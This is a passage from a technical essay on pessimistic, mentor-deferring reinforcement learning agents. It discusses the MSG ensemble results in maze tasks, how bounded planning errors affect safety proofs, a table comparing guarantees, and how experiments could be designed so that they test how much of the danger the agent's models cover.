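Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records, gives a more direct test of pessimism. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, trained several networks to estimate the value of each action. Their agent, MSG, scores an action by the average of the networks' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

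Many earlier methods for training such ensembles compute one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble and train every network towards it. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the resulting penalty for uncertainty can turn into a bonus. This happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 simulations of a simple problem. In MSG, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the agent applies the penalty only at the end, which rules out such a bonus.

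The difference is only two lines of code, but it had a large effect in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a distant goal. The shared-target methods failed completely on the harder mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 networks. MSG did well, especially with more networks. The scores are roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

| Maze | MSG with 4 networks | MSG with 64 networks | Best earlier method in the comparison |
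|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 83.0 | 89.6 | 71.2 |
| Large, "play" data | 46.8 | 72.6 | 39.6 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 58.2 | 71.4 | 47.5 |

Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of their weights between members were unreliable in these mazes. On simpler walking and running tasks, increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 networks made no noticeable difference.

On the large mazes, the 64-network MSG agent also used a value estimate lower than that of its most pessimistic network. It subtracted eight standard deviations from the networks' average, and the lowest of 64 numbers can't be more than about 7.9 below theirs. Subtracting this much can partly make up for networks missing from the ensemble, but if all the networks give the same wrong value, the standard deviation is zero and there is no penalty.

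Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles can't evaluate bad actions accurately if the records contain only good ones. In that case, MSG needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data. A competent mentor provides this kind of record, so an agent that learns from one can't rely on ensemble disagreement alone. The mazes also tested performance more than safety, since an agent that failed to reach the goal missed the reward but received no other penalty.

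### Planning errors

An agent can have the right plausible set and still act dangerously if it plans badly. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof requires that any action causing the event E have a worst-case value of exactly 0. If the planner overestimates that value, the agent may take the action instead of calling its mentor.

Suppose the planner never overestimates a worst-case value by more than a known ε. The proof still holds if, instead of testing for Y = 0, the agent calls the mentor whenever its best estimate is ε or less. Any plan it follows then has an estimate above ε, so the plan's true worst-case value is above 0 and its next action doesn't cause E.

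The limit has to hold for every plan at once, because the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and a network estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 0.1, but there is a 90% chance that at least one does. Taking the lowest estimate over many models instead tends to make the result too low. If a plan is worth 0.5 in each of 100 models, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.37 with the same error distribution.

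Tree search offers no useful limit of this kind in the worst case, as the chains of 25 decisions showed. An agent with a limited planning horizon can also miss a disaster that the plausible models predict correctly. The modified threshold doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the agent from causing E with its next action.

An agent that errs towards caution can keep deferring to the mentor forever. If its estimate of its own value stays 0.05 below its estimate of the mentor's, and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers on 2.5% of steps, however much it has learned.

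### The guarantees compared

Each row of the table changes only one part of the 2020 agent. "Proved" means that a theorem or one of the short arguments above covers the case, and "observed" means that the evidence comes from experiments with related agents. "Lost" means that the original guarantee no longer applies, though the agent might still behave well.

| Approximation | Harm avoided | Mentor's value matched | Queries vanish |
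|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class with the truth | Proved, if the class also has the doctored copies and β is high enough | Proved in the long run, if the mentor's policy is also in its class | Proved on the same conditions, but without a rate |
| Finite class without the truth | Lost, except for events with doctored copies of every model | Lost | Lost |
| Sampled ensemble | Lost; observed in a small image test of consensus sampling | Lost; observed gains in reward from fixed records, without a mentor | Lost |
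| Approximate planner | Proved for the next action, if the error has a known limit and the threshold matches it; otherwise lost | Lost; observed for Mentee in a gridworld | Lost; Mentee's rate of deferring fell slowly |

DistQL doesn't fit any of the rows because it has no world-models, though its gridworld results were good on all three counts.

### Dangers that the designers put there

One objection to the successful experiments is that their designers told the agents about the danger in advance. Mentee started with a 25% probability that any given tile was a trap. The exploding bandit's guardrails had the correct formula for the chance of an explosion and a list of all 1,024 hidden vectors. The restaurant imitator had the mentor's exact policy on its list. These agents had to work out where a danger was or how likely it was, but they never had to discover that such a danger could exist.

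Cohen and Hutter's theorem also requires the class to include the danger, but their class of programs automatically contains the doctored copies. The objection is therefore much stronger against short hand-written lists than against the original agent.

A defender can reply that the experiments test whether the mechanism makes an agent avoid a danger its models include, not how much the model class covers. That test is useful because an agent that fails it has little chance against dangers its models leave out. Such tests have also exposed faults. The bandit showed that a guardrail with a strong guarantee may block every action before it can learn anything, and the simple simulations by Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that a penalty for uncertainty can become a bonus. Both faults would have been harder to diagnose if the danger had also been missing from the models.

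This is a good defence of the experiments, but it limits what we can infer from them. Suppose a model class covers 30% of the dangers an agent will meet, and the mechanism prevents 97% of the harm from those. The mechanism then reliably protects the agent against only about 29% of the dangers, while an experiment whose model class covers every danger would measure 97% protection.

CoinRun comes closer to testing coverage, because nothing in training showed the agent that the coin could move. The agent's confidence signals mostly led it to ask for help after it had run past the coin. But the agent had no plausible set and no pessimism, so its failure doesn't show how a pessimistic agent with a broad model class would have done.

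Two separate teams could test both parts together. The first would write the model class, list the events for the doctored copies and choose β. The second would then design the traps without seeing that list. The teams should report the share of traps that the class covers, the share of covered traps that the agent avoids, and the number of times it calls its mentor. The last number matters because the first team could cover nearly everything by treating every new action as a possible disaster, but the agent would then never try an action before the mentor had. On a 10×10 grid with five actions per tile, this would take only 500 events, and with ten models a β of 0.9999 would be enough.
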